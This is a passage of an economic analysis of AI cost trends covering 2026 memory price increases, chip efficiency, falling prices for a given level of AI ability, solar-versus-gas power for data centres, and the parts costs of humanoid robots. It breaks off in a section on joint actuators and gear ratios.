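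DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Memory shipments rose only about 4% from the previous quarter, so most of the revenue growth came from higher prices. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the shortage. A standard 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the ordinary memory in new servers and PCs, cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. That rise cancelled almost four years of decline at DRAM's historical rate.

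Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, followed the same pattern. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue rose about 400% in a year while the amount shipped rose 14%, so the average price per bit must have more than quadrupled.

Ordinary DRAM prices have risen faster than HBM prices. In the second quarter of 2026, HBM was cheaper than a year earlier, because prices of the existing generation had fallen and the next generation, HBM4, was late, according to a Counterpoint analysis in GamesBeat. Counterpoint links the demand for ordinary DRAM to AI agents, which rely more on general-purpose processors (CPUs) than chatbots do. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's data, AI data centres used to install one CPU for every four AI chips and now install one for every two. Each CPU in Nvidia's new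 Vera Rubin racks also has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation.

HBM prices are likely to catch up with those of ordinary DRAM, because memory makers can use the same wafers for either product and have little reason to sell HBM cheaply while ordinary DRAM is so profitable. Counterpoint's MS Hwang expects HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, the 288 gigabytes on one Rubin chip would cost about $9,200, or more than a fifth of the roughly $42,000 that Epoch's figures imply for a GB300.

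AI servers are getting more expensive. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that some server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after signing contracts, and the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory has tripled. Stanciuc reports that many servers with Nvidia chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027, and that Amazon's cloud business has raised its AI chip prices by 20%.

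If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a 15% surcharge cancels about four months of progress and a 45% surcharge cancels about eleven. A single increase of this size only delays the fall in the cost of computing, but repeated increases would slow the long-run decline.

### A passing shortage or a broken curve?

Memory has been through many shortages. A new factory takes two to three years to build and costs billions of dollars, so supply cannot rise quickly when demand jumps. Prices soar, every manufacturer expands at once, and the new factories open together. Most of a factory's cost is fixed, so manufacturers keep producing even at low prices. DRAM prices peaked in 2018 and roughly halved the following year. They rose again in 2021, and by 2023 Samsung's chip division and SK hynix were losing billions of dollars.

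The current rise appears to come from such a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Profits that large mean prices are far above production costs, and they give the manufacturers plenty of money to expand.

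But Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028, and prices to stay strong through 2027. Price rises have slowed. TrendForce forecasts a rise of 10% to 15% in contract prices for ordinary DRAM in the last quarter of 2026, partly because nearly half of purchases fall under long-term agreements with price caps, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). But TrendForce also expects price rises to speed up again in early 2027, according to a report cited by TechRadar. Peter Shu, chairman of the memory supplier Transcend, expects prices to level off, with little chance of a fall.

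Buyers are also cutting back. Phone and PC shipments have fallen by about 20%, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that high costs are pushing buyers towards smaller memory modules. Past shortages started to end this way. But AI companies are less sensitive to price than phone makers, so their demand may keep memory scarce for longer than the drop in phone sales suggests.

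TechInsights gives two reasons why this cycle may end more gently than earlier ones, with a smaller fall in price. Long-term supply agreements are becoming more common among large buyers, which could make prices less volatile, and the industry increasingly expects margins to settle above their past average. Server memory prices peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018 and eventually fell by 70% to 80%. The same percentage drop from $1.90 would leave the price at 38 to 57 cents, still well above the 20 to 30 cents of a few years ago. The comparison is rough, because today's average includes more HBM, which costs more per bit.

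The same figures suggest that DRAM's long price decline had slowed before the shortage began. A fall from $1 to between 20 and 30 cents over six or seven years is 16% to 24% a year, and adjusting for inflation would add around three percentage points. That is much slower than the historical 36%, even though measuring from a peak exaggerates the decline. A DRAM cell stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Manufacturers have kept the charge up by making capacitors taller and thinner, which gets harder with each generation. Logic transistors do not have to store a charge, so engineers could shrink them for longer.

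Memory prices will therefore probably fall a long way once the new factories open, but the decline after that is more likely to be around 20% a year than 36%. That would still be faster than for almost any product outside electronics. Memory is now the largest component cost of AI chips, so a slower decline in its price would also slow the decline in the cost of the whole chip.

### Computing per watt

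An AI chip's energy efficiency is the number of operations it does per joule, which equals operations per second per watt. Epoch's overview states that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures disagree, because a 40% annual gain would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years is a gain of 29% a year. Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as its A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year, which supports the lower rate.

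The price and energy use of each calculation on AI chips have fallen at roughly the same rate, so a dollar spent on chips adds about as much power demand as it did years ago. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore roughly doubles the power it needs. In many places power is now harder to obtain than money. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total ownership cost. The peak performance per watt of Google's own chips has risen steadily over five generations.

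A chip's peak efficiency is becoming a worse guide to its efficiency in real use. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), Nvidia's Rubin chip does not clearly beat Blackwell on peak operations per joule, because it draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, up from about 1. Its gains appear when many chips work together. Rubin's memory delivers about 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the Blackwell B200, and faster links between chips also cut the energy spent on moving data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that peak operations per watt do not predict how much energy a chip uses to serve real users, since most of that energy goes on moving data.

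Measurements of finished work can therefore give much larger gains. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured the accuracy per joule of AI models small enough to run outside a data centre. Accuracy per joule improved 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of 3.0 and better hardware a factor of 5.9. The hardware gain includes faster memory and specialised circuits that finish each question sooner, so it is not comparable with the 30% to 40% a year for peak efficiency. Small devices also had more room to improve, and data centre chips are still more efficient at the same tasks.

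### The price of a given ability

People who use AI mostly pay for answers, and the price of an answer depends on how many operations a model needs to produce it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly that price has fallen. They took standard tests of AI ability, counted the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) each model used to complete a test, and multiplied them by the lowest price that any provider charged. Then they fitted

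log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where β₂ shows how quickly the price changes for models with the same score. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the main results include only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them.

Gundlach and colleagues then separated the causes. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of the hardware. The fall in the price of open-weight models therefore mostly reflects hardware and algorithms. The researchers divided that fall by the fall in hardware prices, which they took to be 30% a year, to get the contribution of algorithms. The table shows the factor by which each cause cut the price each year, with the remainder attributed to competition.

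| Test | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% interval | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | | | |

The factors in each row multiply together, so their shares of the fall are measured on a logarithmic scale. On the science test, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall and hardware for about a fifth. On the mathematics test, algorithms account for about half and hardware for about a seventh. Using Epoch's 49% improvement for hardware instead of 30% cheaper chips would barely change these shares, since it raises the hardware factor from 1.4 to 1.5. The software result rests on only 13 observations and is consistent with no fall.

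Earlier estimates of the price decline were higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with some estimates reaching 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to measuring the price of a whole test rather than the price per token. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so they may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

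Algorithms have lowered prices most for abilities that models gained only recently. On the science test, the price of the highest level of performance fell by a factor of 31 a year, while that of the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7, not much faster than it would from better hardware alone. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model instead of only the best value ones, the price fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, and the gain from algorithms disappeared. So a buyer can get the fivefold to tenfold fall by continually switching to the best value model, but the fall seems to slow as an ability gets older.

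The part of the cost that depends on algorithms follows neither electronics nor materials. A better algorithm needs no factory or raw material, and a company that finds one can use it on every chip it already owns. Its spread does not depend on how many units have been built, so an experience curve can't be used to predict when the next improvement will come. But algorithms still run on hardware, so the price of an answer can't fall below the cost of the chips and electricity that the most efficient method needs.

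A fivefold annual fall in the price of a given level of AI ability more than offsets a 45% rise in the price of a server. A buyer who needed the same ability would still pay about 70% less after a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* makes the related argument that even if scarce computing forces companies to offer smaller models, those models will soon match today's best.

Buyers who always want the best model face the opposite trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because each improvement required much more computing. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, the bill for the best answer rises tenfold. About half of the measured progress on the science test came with higher spending per test. A forecast of AI deployment costs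 therefore has to specify whether users will stay at the same level of ability or keep moving to the newest one.

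## Does electricity for AI follow solar panels or gas turbines?

Every answer from an AI system uses some electricity, however good chips and algorithms become. A developer who needs new power for a data centre can buy solar panels and batteries, which factories make in huge numbers, or a gas-fired plant, which needs heavy machinery and fuel. Solar modules have become far cheaper since the 1950s, while the price of coal has no long-term trend. Gas is still the dominant fuel for energy projects tied to AI, according to *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says* (Marshall, 2026).

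### Solar and battery prices since 2013

Solar module prices fell faster after 2013 than before. By 2024, standard Chinese modules sold for export at roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond had forecast a continued fall of 10% a year from the 2013 price of $0.82, which would have left the price at about $0.26.

Part of the extra fall came from lower manufacturer profits. Module prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's yearly survey, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that competition pushed prices close to the cost of production. Investment in clean-technology factories has since more than halved, and in April 2026 China ended a tax rebate on some solar exports. Manufacturers are now trying to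 charge more, with mixed results. In the third quarter they raised their asking prices outside China, but buyers kept most of their bargaining power, according to SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026). European prices rose in October after two months of falls, according to *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026).

Modules make up a much smaller share of the cost of solar power than they did in 2013. The average large solar farm that opened in 2025 cost $667 per kilowatt, and at $0.10 a watt the modules account for about 15% of that. The rest pays for frames, cables, inverters (which convert the panels' current for the grid), labour, permits and a grid connection. Farmer and Lafond warned that these other costs had fallen more slowly than module costs. They have still fallen a long way, because the whole farm became 88% cheaper between 2010 and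 2025, more than cheaper modules alone could have achieved. Dardour and colleagues expect a further fall of about 40% by 2035.

The cost of solar electricity, however, has stopped falling for now. Analysts usually measure it as a levelised cost, the price per megawatt-hour (MWh) that would recover everything a plant costs over its life. Dardour and colleagues put it at $44 per MWh in 2025, the same as in 2024, although solar farms had become 6% cheaper to build. Higher financing costs and slightly lower output cancelled the saving. A solar farm needs no fuel, so nearly all its costs come at the start and its owner is unusually exposed to interest rates. Investors require a yearly return, after inflation, that ranges from about 3% in countries such as the United States to over 10% in the riskiest economies.

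Batteries are the part whose cost has recently fallen faster. The installed cost of a large battery that can run for four hours fell by close to 30% in 2025, to about $140 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage, 95% below its 2010 level. BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026) reports a similar yearly fall. Pack prices for storage then rose in 2026, to $89 per kWh, but BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou told Kothari that prices had peaked early in the year and were falling again by December, so the rise looks temporary.

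Battery storage prices differ more between countries than they fall in a year. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* reports that complete systems averaged $73 per kWh in China in 2025, $177 in Europe and $219 in the United States. An American data centre therefore pays about three times the Chinese price for much the same technology.

### What a gas plant costs now

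Most large new gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas to spin one turbine, then use the hot exhaust to make steam for another. The average American project cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up 66% in two years, according to a BloombergNEF analysis in Saul, *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says*.

A 66% rise to $2,157 implies a 2023 cost of about $1,300. The widely quoted figure for 2023 is "less than $1,500", but a rise from $1,500 would be only 44%. The $1,300 estimate fits a separate study by the research group GridLab and others, summarised by Latitude Media, which found costs of $1,116 to $1,427 for plants due to open soon and $2,000 or more for those due in 2030 or 2031.

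The increase is very different when measured from other starting costs. Hart Energy cites US Energy Information Administration figures of $722 per kilowatt for 2022 and about $894 for 2023, and the cost has risen 141% from the 2023 figure. But the government data cover plants that have already opened, whose owners ordered their turbines years before, while BloombergNEF used utilities' filings for planned plants. The consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) likewise warns in its *Resource Cost (RECOST) Model Updated for Q1 2026* (2026) that plants opening in 2026 look cheap because their developers bought the main equipment more than two years earlier. E3 expects the median combined-cycle plant that opens in 2030 to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt.

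Turbines account for less than half of the increase in the cost of a gas plant. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts a turbine price of $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, 195% above 2019. That implies a 2019 price of about $203 and a rise of roughly $400 over eight years, while the whole plant became about $860 per kilowatt more expensive in two. Construction labour, engineering contractors, transformers, switchgear, steel piping and grid connections have also become more expensive, and data centres compete for many of them.

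#### The blade bottleneck

In a large modern turbine, the gas reaches the first row of blades at around 1,500°C, above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. Cool air flowing through narrow channels inside each blade and a ceramic coating on the outside keep the metal from melting. The metal also has to withstand the pull of spinning 50 or 60 times a second. Ordinary metal is made of many small crystals, and under heat and tension it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them.

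Foundries avoid this by growing the whole blade as one crystal. They pour molten alloy into a ceramic mould and slowly lower the mould out of the furnace, so the metal hardens from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. Workers then dissolve the ceramic core that shaped the air channels and inspect the blade, which may be scrapped if it has a stray crystal or a blocked channel. Only a few suppliers can do this at scale, and they also serve jet engine makers. A new supplier needs special furnaces, trained staff and years of testing before a turbine maker will trust its blades.

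Wood Mackenzie puts global turbine orders at 110 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year. Those orders would take about 20 months to fill, which fits its report that order books are full through 2027. Yet buyers face waits of up to six years. Some are paying for reservations, including two Kentucky utilities that gave the manufacturer GE Vernova $25 million to reserve one turbine for a plant due in 2030.

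GE Vernova aims to go from about 50 large gas turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by late 2026, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans to double its capacity through 2028. Manufacturers have reason to be careful about expanding further. American orders reached 51 GW in 2025. After peaking at 66 GW in 2000, however, they ran between zero and 11 GW a year for most of the time until 2023, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Factories sized for the 2000 peak would have stood mostly idle for two decades.

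Most of the increase in plant costs therefore seems to come from a shortage. E3 (2026) expects no relief this decade, but in its middle scenario plant costs gradually return to pre-2025 levels by the late 2030s. That scenario assumes demand will grow less abruptly after 2030. S&P Global estimates that American data centres could use from 400 to more than 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2035. If they use close to the top of that range, the shortage would probably last longer.

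Even in the optimistic scenario, the price of gas plants only returns to its old level, without the long decline that solar modules had, and operators still have to buy fuel. Cheap gas keeps the levelised cost of new plants in the United States at about $53 per MWh, while the cost in Italy, Germany and Japan is approaching $100. Doug Giuffre of S&P Global expects data centres and liquefied gas exports to both raise demand for American gas, which could push up its price.

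### Why cheap panels do not make cheap constant power

A data centre needs nearly the same power at 3 a.m. as at noon. In West Texas, one of the better places for solar power in the United States, a sun-tracking panel produces on average about 28% of its maximum output. The owner therefore has to build several times as much solar capacity as the site uses and store the surplus for the night. Batteries lose some energy in charging and discharging, so the owner needs still more panels.

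At a typical six acres per megawatt, the solar panels for a 600 MW data centre, including the extra ones, would cover about 16,000 acres, more than the land area of Manhattan. That much land is affordable in a desert but impractical to find beside the data centres of northern Virginia.

Grid connections also cost more per MWh for solar than for gas. If a connection costs $200 per kilowatt, annualising it at 10% gives $20 a year. A solar farm that averages 28% of its maximum output spreads that $20 over about 2.5 MWh a year, or $8 per MWh. A gas plant that runs 90% of the time spreads it over 7.9 MWh, or $2.50 per MWh. Placing batteries beside the panels helps, because the connection can then carry power after dark. Dardour and colleagues estimate that sharing land, connection and other equipment cuts the cost of building solar and batteries together by about a fifth. They also give connection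 delays, slow permits and higher installation costs as reasons why solar electricity costs $62 per MWh in the United States and $65 in Germany but $36 in China, although all three countries use essentially the same panels.

When solar panels and batteries supply most of a site's power, the few remaining hours of the year are the most expensive to cover. Keeping a 627 MW site running through three sunless days would take another 45 gigawatt-hours of storage, which would cost about $9.5 billion at $210 per kWh and sit unused most of the year. A simple gas turbine of the same capacity would cost about $1.1 billion at the $1,700 per kilowatt that E3 expects for 2030, and it would burn little fuel because it would seldom run.

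### The West Texas comparison

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compares two ways to power a 627 MW data centre in West Texas from its own plant, without relying on the grid. A combined-cycle gas plant costs about $2.9 billion over 20 years, or $61 per MWh. Solar panels with batteries cost $6.2 billion, or $130 per MWh. (The article also gives the gap as $3.5 billion, although its totals differ by $3.3 billion.)

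S&P Global assumes that all the solar power passes through a battery that returns 80% of it. The capacity needed is therefore

627 MW ÷ (0.284 × 0.80) ≈ 2,760 MW

S&P Global uses a slightly smaller figure, 2,705 MW of solar panels, which cost $3.0 billion installed at $1,118 per kilowatt. The battery can deliver 903 MW for ten hours, enough to run the site for about 14 hours before losses, and costs $1.9 billion at about $210 per kWh. Upkeep adds $1.3 billion. The gas plant costs only $1.4 billion to build, and fuel and upkeep add about $1.5 billion.

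The table changes the solar assumptions and leaves upkeep as it is.

| Change to the solar option | 20-year cost |
|---|---|
| None | $6.2 billion |
| 40% of the site's power comes straight from the panels | $6.0 billion |
| Batteries at the world average of $140 per kWh | $5.6 billion |
| 30% tax credit on batteries | $5.6 billion |
| Solar farm at the world average of $667 per kW | $5.0 billion |
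| Free batteries | $4.3 billion |
| World-average batteries and panels, 40% of power used directly | $4.2 billion |

No single change brings the solar option down to $2.9 billion, not even free batteries, because the panels and their upkeep alone cost more than the gas plant and its fuel. Using the world-average solar price also favors solar. The average farm runs at 16% of its maximum output, and part of the higher price in Texas pays for equipment that produces more electricity from each kilowatt of capacity. S&P Global's battery price is realistic for an American buyer, since it is slightly below the 2025 national average.

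American tax credits could help, but they now favour batteries over solar. According to E3, solar projects had to begin construction by July 2026 to qualify, while batteries remain fully eligible through 2032 if they meet limits on Chinese equipment.

The result would reverse if solar were cheaper and gas more expensive. The solar option would cost $4.2 billion if solar farms and batteries were bought at world-average prices and some of the power went straight to the servers. If the price of gas also doubled, the gas option would cost a little over $4 billion.

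Cheaper finance would narrow the gap too. S&P Global's totals and prices per MWh are consistent with a discount rate of nearly 10% a year. At 5%, gas would cost about $52 per MWh and solar with batteries about $99. The lower rate helps solar more because it requires much more spending at the start. Finance and equipment prices probably explain why other estimates are so much lower. A project at Al Dhafra, in the United Arab Emirates, is to supply a constant 1 GW from 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries. That is more equipment per unit of demand than S&P Global assumes, yet the power should cost about $70 per MWh. Dardour and colleagues estimate $54 to $82 per MWh for good sites at 95% reliability, and expect costs to fall by around another 40% by 2035. If the Texas system became 40% cheaper, it would cost $78 per MWh, still more than the gas plant does now.

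Neither option supplies power constantly, and they are not equally reliable. A system with 95% reliability falls short for about 440 hours a year. S&P Global notes that a combined-cycle plant is typically down 2% of the time for faults and 7% for maintenance, or 788 hours a year. The $2.9 billion total for gas excludes backup power for those hours, and the solar total excludes backup for a run of cloudy days or snow on the panels.

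Timing may matter more than either total. S&P Global assumes that both plants open in 2028, but a buyer ordering a turbine now may wait until the 2030s. Dardour and colleagues report that solar, wind and battery projects typically take one to two years once they have permits and a grid connection. If all 627 MW went to servers, their annualised cost at Epoch AI's prices would be around $376 million a month, so leaving them idle for about nine months would cost as much as the $3.3 billion premium for solar. A company would not normally buy servers years before it had power, so the real loss would be the business it missed while waiting, which is harder to estimate but could be larger.

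A data centre can also use both solar panels and gas turbines. BloombergNEF finds that panels with four-hour batteries can meet a substantial share of a data centre's demand for less than gas, especially in California and parts of Texas. Projects of this kind added worldwide in 2025 deliver power at an average of $57 per MWh. A site could run on panels and batteries for most of the year and use a gas turbine for the remaining hours, which avoids the most expensive part of an all-solar system.

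### Will the cost of intelligence converge to the cost of electricity?

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" if data centre production is automated. In his scenario, robots mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

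Electricity is about 7% of the annual cost of an AI data centre. For the total to fall to twice the electricity bill, the servers and the building would have to become about 93% cheaper per watt. Faster chips alone do not achieve this, because they have cut the price and the energy use of each calculation at roughly the same rate, which leaves electricity's share about the same.

The table shows how much some large savings would reduce the cost of a 1 GW site. It uses Epoch AI's purchase prices and Bernstein's estimate that Nvidia's gross profit is 29% of the purchase price. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

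| Change | Servers, per year | Building, per year | Electricity, per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | 6% |
| Nvidia earns no gross profit | $4.1 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | 9% |
| The building costs half as much | $4.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion | 10% |
| Servers last ten years instead of five | $2.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion | 15% |

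After all of that, electricity is still less than a sixth of the cost. For it to become the main cost, chips, memory, packaging, buildings and their financing would all have to become nearly free, and every supplier's profits would have to shrink.

The best argument for Altman's claim is that raw materials, such as the silicon in the chips and the copper in the building, make up very little of this cost. Most of it pays for labour, machinery and profit along the supply chain. In principle, robots could do all of that work and competition could remove the profit. Some products have already reached the state Altman describes, where electricity is most of the cost. An old 60-watt light bulb cost less than a dollar and used about $9 of electricity over its life, at 15 cents per kWh. Chips could end up the same way if they stopped improving, because owners would keep them until they failed and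 manufacturers would compete only on price.

The strongest argument against the claim that electricity will come to dominate the cost of AI is that the same robots would make electricity cheaper too. Equipment, installation and finance make up almost the whole cost of solar power with batteries, as they do for a data centre. Electricity would become the main cost only if it kept some cost that automation could not remove, such as gas or scarce land, while chips did not. The prediction also depends on robots that can run whole supply chains, which do not yet exist, and on chips selling for close to what they cost to make. Memory prices in 2026 show how far the price of a scarce component can rise above its production cost.

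Altman has made two related but separate claims. In *Three Observations*, an earlier essay, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Most of that fall comes from models that need fewer calculations, which reduces both the electricity and the chip time used for each answer. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that in 2026 he described AI as a future utility that people would buy on a meter, like electricity or water. Even if AI is sold that way, its price could remain many times the cost of the power.

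## Which parts of a robot get cheaper like electronics, and which do not?

Robots could make data centres cheaper only if the robots were cheap themselves. Like a data centre, a robot mixes two kinds of cost, since its computer, cameras and motion sensors come from the electronics industry, while its motors, gears and frame come from metalworking. The best-documented examples are humanoids, robots shaped roughly like a person, because research groups publish full parts lists for small ones and consultancies estimate the cost of industrial ones.

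### What the parts cost

Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) provides free plans for a pair of walking robot legs whose parts cost about $2,500. TechEBlog's *Hugging Face LeRobot Humanoid Open-Source Robot* lists parts including twelve actuators (the units that move the joints), a motion sensor, a Raspberry Pi 5 computer and up to 4 kg of plastic for 3D printing. At about $20 a kilogram, the plastic costs up to $80, or about 3% of the total.

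*Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao et al., 2025) lists the price of every part of a complete small humanoid, 0.8 metres tall and weighing 16 kg. The parts cost $4,312 in total at American prices and $3,236 at Chinese prices. The table compares the American prices with the cost shares for commercial humanoids in McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

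| Part | Berkeley Humanoid Lite | Share | Share in commercial humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | $3,512 | 81% | 40–60% |
| Sensors | $13 | 0.3% | 10–20% |
| Computing and control | $233 | 5% | 10–15% |
| Battery | $70 | 2% | 5–10% |
| Structure | $289 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Grippers, wiring and other parts | $195 | 5% | 10–15% |
| Total parts cost | $4,312 | 100% | $30,000–150,000 |

Other estimates of the actuators' share are lower. The market research firm Interact Analysis, cited in Humanoid's *BOM Costs*, puts it above 50% for simple humanoids and above 30% for those with dexterous hands and advanced sensors. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects that a full-size humanoid in 2035 will have $11,000 of parts, including $4,000 (36%) for body actuators and $1,400 (13%) for hands. The estimated shares range from about a third to four-fifths, mostly because better hands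 and sensors add to the cost of the other parts. Actuators are the largest item in every estimate. The total cost varies far more, by a factor of 60 between the LeRobot legs and the most expensive commercial machine.

Assembly adds 40 to 60 hours of manual work per robot, or $1,600 to $2,400 at $40 an hour, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026), a blog analysis that relies on a patent database. It also describes a factory in Foshan, China, that finishes one humanoid every 30 minutes on a 24-stage line. If one worker staffs each stage, that is 12 hours of labour per robot, not counting the work already done on the joints. Routing cables through moving joints and calibrating the finished machine are hard to automate, but assembly is too small a part of the cost to explain today's prices.

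A robot's battery is expensive even though battery technology is cheap. At the 2026 average pack price of $117 per kilowatt-hour, 2 kilowatt-hours of storage would cost $234. If the battery makes up 5% to 10% of a robot's $46,000 parts cost, it costs $2,300 to $4,600. The cells already follow the battery industry's experience curve, so most of the difference probably comes from small production runs, custom housings and safety testing. Much of it should disappear as production grows.

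A robot's frame gets cheaper in steps, when its maker changes the manufacturing process. Cutting a one-off part from solid metal takes hours. Die casting forms a similar part in a minute or two but needs an expensive mould. A $50,000 mould adds $500 to each part in a run of 100 and $1 in a run of 50,000. Beyond that volume, the part costs little more than its metal and machine time, so making more saves almost nothing.

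*Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to make parts in small numbers, by embedding flat aluminium plates, cut with a water jet, inside 3D-printed plastic shells. In simulation, a shin built this way was 8.3 times as stiff as a purely plastic one. The whole robot, which is 1.1 metres tall and weighs 20 kg, costs about $6,800 to build, compared with $16,000 for Duke University's slightly shorter but heavier design, which uses machined metal parts.

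### Sensors

Cameras, motion sensors and lidar became cheap when manufacturers learned to make their working parts on semiconductor wafers. Kodak's first professional digital camera, on sale from 1991, took 1.3-megapixel pictures and cost $20,000 or more. A phone maker now pays a few dollars for a camera module with ten times as many pixels.

Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, have also become much cheaper. In the early 1990s, a crash sensor for a car's airbag was assembled from small mechanical parts and cost tens of dollars. Analog Devices then etched the moving part into silicon and sold the chip for about $5. A chip that measures acceleration and rotation in all three directions now costs around a dollar in bulk, and the one in the Berkeley robot costs $13 on a ready-made circuit board. But the readings from cheap sensors drift, and McKinsey notes that not all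 of these sensors are stable enough for a robot balancing on two legs.

Lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, is the robot part that most recently started getting cheaper like electronics. The American company Velodyne sold an early model with 64 lasers, used on experimental self-driving cars, for about $75,000. Each laser and its detector were separate components, and technicians had to align every pair by hand. Newer designs put a row of lasers on one chip and the detectors on another, so a machine aligns the optics once for the whole array. Custom chips also replaced the circuit boards that timed the pulses.

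The Chinese manufacturer RoboSense sold its lidars for cars at an average of about 22,500 yuan in 2020 and 2,600 yuan in 2024, a fall of 42% a year. The 2020 price was for a few hundred early units, so the 42% figure overstates the long-run rate. From 2022, when RoboSense was already selling tens of thousands, the price fell about 22% a year. A rival, Hesai, announced a basic model for 2025 at under $200. Lidars still need lenses, a housing and usually a moving mirror, which do not shrink as chips do, so the decline will probably slow further.

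#### Force and touch

A six-axis force sensor, which sits in a wrist or ankle, measures push and twist in all three directions. Its core is a block of metal with thin beams cut into it. Technicians glue strain gauges, small strips of foil whose electrical resistance changes when they stretch, onto the beams. No two sensors come out the same, because a gauge may sit a fraction of a millimetre off its mark. The maker therefore has to load each one with known forces and work out its own conversion:

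F = C × v

Here v is the list of six voltages from the gauges, F is the list of three forces and three torques, and C is a table of 36 numbers specific to that sensor. McKinsey describes production as calibration-intensive, with little automation and little benefit from the car or phone industries. Established brands typically charge several thousand dollars per sensor, and newer Chinese suppliers sell cheaper models. No public price series is long enough to calculate a learning rate.

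Four such sensors at $2,000 each would cost $8,000, which largely explains why sensors make up 10% to 20% of the parts cost in commercial humanoids and almost nothing in the Berkeley robot. Some designers leave these sensors out. An electric motor's torque is nearly proportional to its current, so a robot with low-friction gears can estimate the force on a joint from the motor current, which its electronics already measure. The estimate is less accurate than a sensor's reading but adds almost nothing to the cost.

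Tactile skins, which give a robot hand a sense of touch, have no standard design yet. Roland Berger estimates that human-level touch requires more than 100 sensors per hand. One promising design places a tiny camera behind a soft gel pad and calculates pressure from how the gel deforms. This replaces many delicate sensors with one cheap image chip, although the gel wears out. If this design becomes standard, the cost of touch sensing could fall as lidar's did.

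### What is inside a joint

In a typical rotary actuator, drive electronics switch the battery's current between copper coils wound on a steel core. The coils pull on permanent magnets fixed to a rotor, which spins quickly but with little torque. A gearbox reduces the speed and increases the torque. Bearings hold the output steady against sideways loads. An encoder, usually a small magnet above a sensor chip, sends the angle to the electronics.

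The choice of gearbox determines much of the cost. With a gear ratio of N,

output torque = N × motor torque × efficiency

inertia felt at the output = N² × rotor inertia

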